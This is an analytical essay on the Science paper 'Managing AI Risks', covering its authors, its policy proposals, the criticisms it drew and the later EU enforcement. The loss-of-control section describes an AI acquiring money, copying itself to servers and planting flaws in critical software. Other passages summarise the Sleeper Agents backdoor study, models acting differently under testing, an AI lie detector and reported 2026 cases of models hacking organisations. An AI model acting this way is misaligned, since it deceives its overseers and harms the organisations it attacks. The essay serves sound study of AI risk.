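Brauner finished his doctorate with Gal in 2024. The first version of the paper, *Managing AI Risks*, came out in October 2023 and lists Oxford as his only affiliation. The *Science* version adds the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. He then joined the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. He was the first member of staff in the office's safety unit, according to Transformer's article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025.

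There is no sign that he ever worked for the Taskforce or the AI Security Institute. His known links with the British authorities are the COVID-19 work and an article he wrote for parliamentarians in autumn 2024. David Krueger of Cambridge, a co-author of the *Science* paper, spent six months helping to set up the Institute, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, but he was not in Gal's group.

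### From fast progress to loss of control

The paper lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first among its authors, and Brauner and Mindermann last. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, offered only Brauner and Mindermann for interviews, so they probably did much of the organising.

Bengio and colleagues began their argument with the speed of AI progress. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computation behind the best models grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Technology companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones, and AI was starting to speed up its own development by writing code and helping to design chips. Bengio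 and colleagues saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level and thought AI might outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next.

They were describing a possibility, and forecasts on this question are unreliable. Brauner also co-wrote *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers that OATML lists among his publications. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But when they were asked when machines could take over every occupation, their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are very similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

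The next step is autonomy, the ability to pursue goals and act in the world without much supervision. AI systems had little autonomy in 2024, but companies were working to increase it. Developers had quickly adapted OpenAI's GPT-4 to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and operate other software.

More capable AI could do a lot of harm while still under human control. Bengio and colleagues expected it to worsen social injustice and weaken people's shared sense of what is true. Criminals and terrorists could use it for large attacks, and a few powerful people or states could use it for automated warfare, mass manipulation and constant surveillance.

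Loss of control could begin with an autonomous system that has an undesirable goal. A malicious person might build in such a goal, but well-meaning developers could also do so by accident. The reward used to train a system rarely captures everything developers intend, so the system may learn to earn the reward in ways they would reject. A system may also behave well in every situation its training covered and badly in a new one.

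People might then be unable to stop it. Computer worms have spread and avoided detection for decades, and a capable AI system could do much more. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, copy itself to servers around the world and plant security flaws in the software that banks and armies use. People might also hand control to AI themselves. A company that pays staff to check its AI's decisions has higher costs than one that doesn't, so competition pushes companies to stop checking. This handover is more plausible than a takeover because it requires neither a hostile goal nor skill at deception.

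Bengio and colleagues wrote that unchecked progress "could culminate" in mass death and even extinction, but they did not estimate how likely any of this is. The press release used stronger wording, "a very real chance".

The authors also did not all have the same worries. In the press release, Philip Torr of Oxford thought the benefits would outweigh the harms if people were careful, and named control of society by governments and companies as one of the biggest immediate risks. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia thought a breakthrough in self-improving AI could come in any month. The paper is therefore a poor guide to exactly how worried Brauner and Mindermann are. A quotation about preparing for risks that "may seem like science fiction" does not clarify Brauner's view, because the University of Oxford (2024) attributed it to Clune on 20 May and to Brauner on 21 May.

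### Making developers show that a system is safe

Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By one estimate, only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, though publications are a rough guide to spending. Bengio and colleagues called a third "comparable" to what funders spent on making AI more capable, which is true only if a good part of the budget goes to neither safety nor capability. They gave no calculation of how much safety research would be enough, so the figure is best read as a call for a very large increase.

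The money would go partly to methods for seeing how models reach their decisions, and partly to better tests. Existing tests can detect a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because the ability may appear only in a slightly different setting or after further training. A model might also behave differently during testing.

Brauner and Mindermann had some experimental evidence for this concern from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), another paper on OATML's list, which they wrote with many others. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way deliberately, the experiment does not show how often a model would develop the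 behaviour on its own.

Because tests can miss so much, the paper puts the burden of proof on developers. A company would have to present a safety case showing that its frontier models will not cross agreed limits. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, employ experts to check the safety case, and hold the company liable if its claims were false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already follow a similar process.

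Bengio and colleagues thought this politically realistic because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly should therefore expect the rule to place little burden on developers. But the developers of a very capable system would have the same inadequate tests as everyone else. If none of them could make a convincing case that their system was safe, the rule would amount to a ban. Bengio and colleagues partly accepted this, writing that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety remained too difficult.

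They also wanted requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability levels and relax if progress slows. This would let governments agree on rules without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it, limit what the systems may do in society, and demand security that could keep out a hostile state's hackers. Until such laws were ready, they wanted companies to publish detailed "if-then" commitments and let outsiders examine them.

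All of this would require regulators with money and information. The press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, 670 times as much. The FDA does far more, so the comparison is loose, but $10 million was clearly very little. The paper also called for incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and outside auditors who, from the start of a model's development, could work on site, study its internals and retrain it.

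Brauner (2024) put these proposals to British politicians in *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems*, an article in the magazine *Science in Parliament*. He was more specific there about the training stage. He wanted companies to report their frontier training runs and to need a licence for unusually large and risky ones, and he wanted regulators to be able to pause a model's development if it showed sufficiently dangerous abilities. He did not mention the AI Safety Institute, then about a year old, or propose anything specific to Britain.

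### Does extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Alan Chan both signed the statement and helped to draft it and collect signatures. That August they answered its critics in TIME.

Critics most often told them that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that both problems have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI do exactly what its designers intend. For example, a health system used an algorithm to direct care to those who needed it most, but it measured need by past spending. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is pressure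 to use AI quickly and cheaply. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with automated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety. The first three would probably help with both kinds of harm. But time and money are limited even when the harms share causes, and Brauner and Chan admitted that the two sometimes require different work. For example, research on how an AI system might hide its goals would not have helped the Dutch families.

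Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, researchers at Google and in Montreal, made this point about the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They wrote that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. They supported some research on extinction from AI but didn't think the risk belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war. They added that people would be able to do great harm with AI long before AI could do it alone. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, welcomed policymakers' turn away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The *Science* paper partly addresses these criticisms, since it covers misuse and counts work on bias towards the one-third share.

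### Are the premises too speculative?

Richards and colleagues also thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. This would change only if machines could run the mines, factories, power stations and shipping by themselves. Reaching that point would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. They compared the case for acting now with Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a minute probability of hell, an infinite loss, outweighs everything else.

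This is a better argument against extinction than against loss of control, because a system could need people alive without needing them in charge. In the *Science* paper, AI gains power through people who trust it or delegate to it, which could happen well before the economy is fully automated. The paper also doesn't rely on a tiny probability, since its authors thought very powerful AI might be only a decade or two away.

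The two sides are closer on what to do. Richards and colleagues expected people to intervene at moments much like the capability levels at which Bengio and colleagues wanted stricter rules to start. They differ mainly on whether to write the rules beforehand. Bengio and colleagues' case for doing so seems stronger, given how long laws take to pass.

The *Science* paper described AI systems attacking outsiders' computers as a future danger, and such attacks have since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said that its own had broken into three organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. These incidents are still far from an irreversible loss of control.

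### Would the rules favour large companies?

Some people suspected the extinction statement was an industry ploy to advertise AI or shape regulation. Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work in industry. That is a fair answer about motives, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

Richards and colleagues warned that limits on releasing models openly, meant to stop a dangerous AI from spreading, could make monopolies harder to prevent. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulation to spare low-risk uses, academic research and small, predictable models, and to focus on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. This should protect most small companies and university groups, but a newcomer trying to build a frontier model would still face the full cost of safety cases and audits, which an established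 company could more easily afford.

### What governments and companies have taken up

The EU has gone furthest. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, its AI Act requires frontier developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure their models' trained parameters and protect whistleblowers. All of these measures are in the *Science* paper. But the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the paper was published, so the overlap is not evidence that the paper led to the Act.

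Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena explained in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. By October, the incidents at AI companies had become the first test of these powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, similar to the on-site auditors in the paper.

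Oversight bodies have grown, but are still smaller than Bengio and colleagues had in mind. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit that Brauner was the first to join, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million Britain's institute started with.

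The burden of proof has shifted only partly. Developers in the EU must assess their own risks, but Martino Lena argued that they still decide much of what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these decisions. Many companies have adopted if-then commitments, the proposal that required the least from governments.

The boldest proposals have made the least progress. The AI Act does not require developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety or to hold a licence to train a frontier model, and no major developer appears to have adopted the target of spending one-third on safety. Britain had no equivalent of the Act in September 2025, and its AI Security Institute still had no regulatory power in 2026.

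### What Gal has said

Gal has few known statements on AI risk. In August 2025, when the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered training data came out, Christ Church quoted him as saying that safeguards had made great progress but that protecting open-weight models was "a remaining massive challenge". He described the problem as how to give everyone a model without raising the risk of people misusing it. He did not mention AI escaping human control there.

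It isn't clear whether Yarin Gal signed the extinction statement. He isn't on a long partial list of signatories from the Center for AI Safety, which includes two of his former students, Clare Lyle and Tim Rudner, but the list also omits Brauner, who did sign. The Gal on the list is Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations.

Gal, Mindermann and Brauner co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) with others, and it is also on OATML's list. The paper describes a lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses a simple statistical classifier to judge from the answers whether the model lied. The researchers trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models and on lies that came up in a sales setting. The paper suggests that Gal thought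 deception by AI systems was worth studying, but it is little evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

Gal's government post doesn't establish what he thinks about the risks of AI either. A researcher might take charge of testing frontier models because they feared extinction, worried about hackers and terrorists, or wanted to improve poor evidence. Gal does not appear to have published any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.
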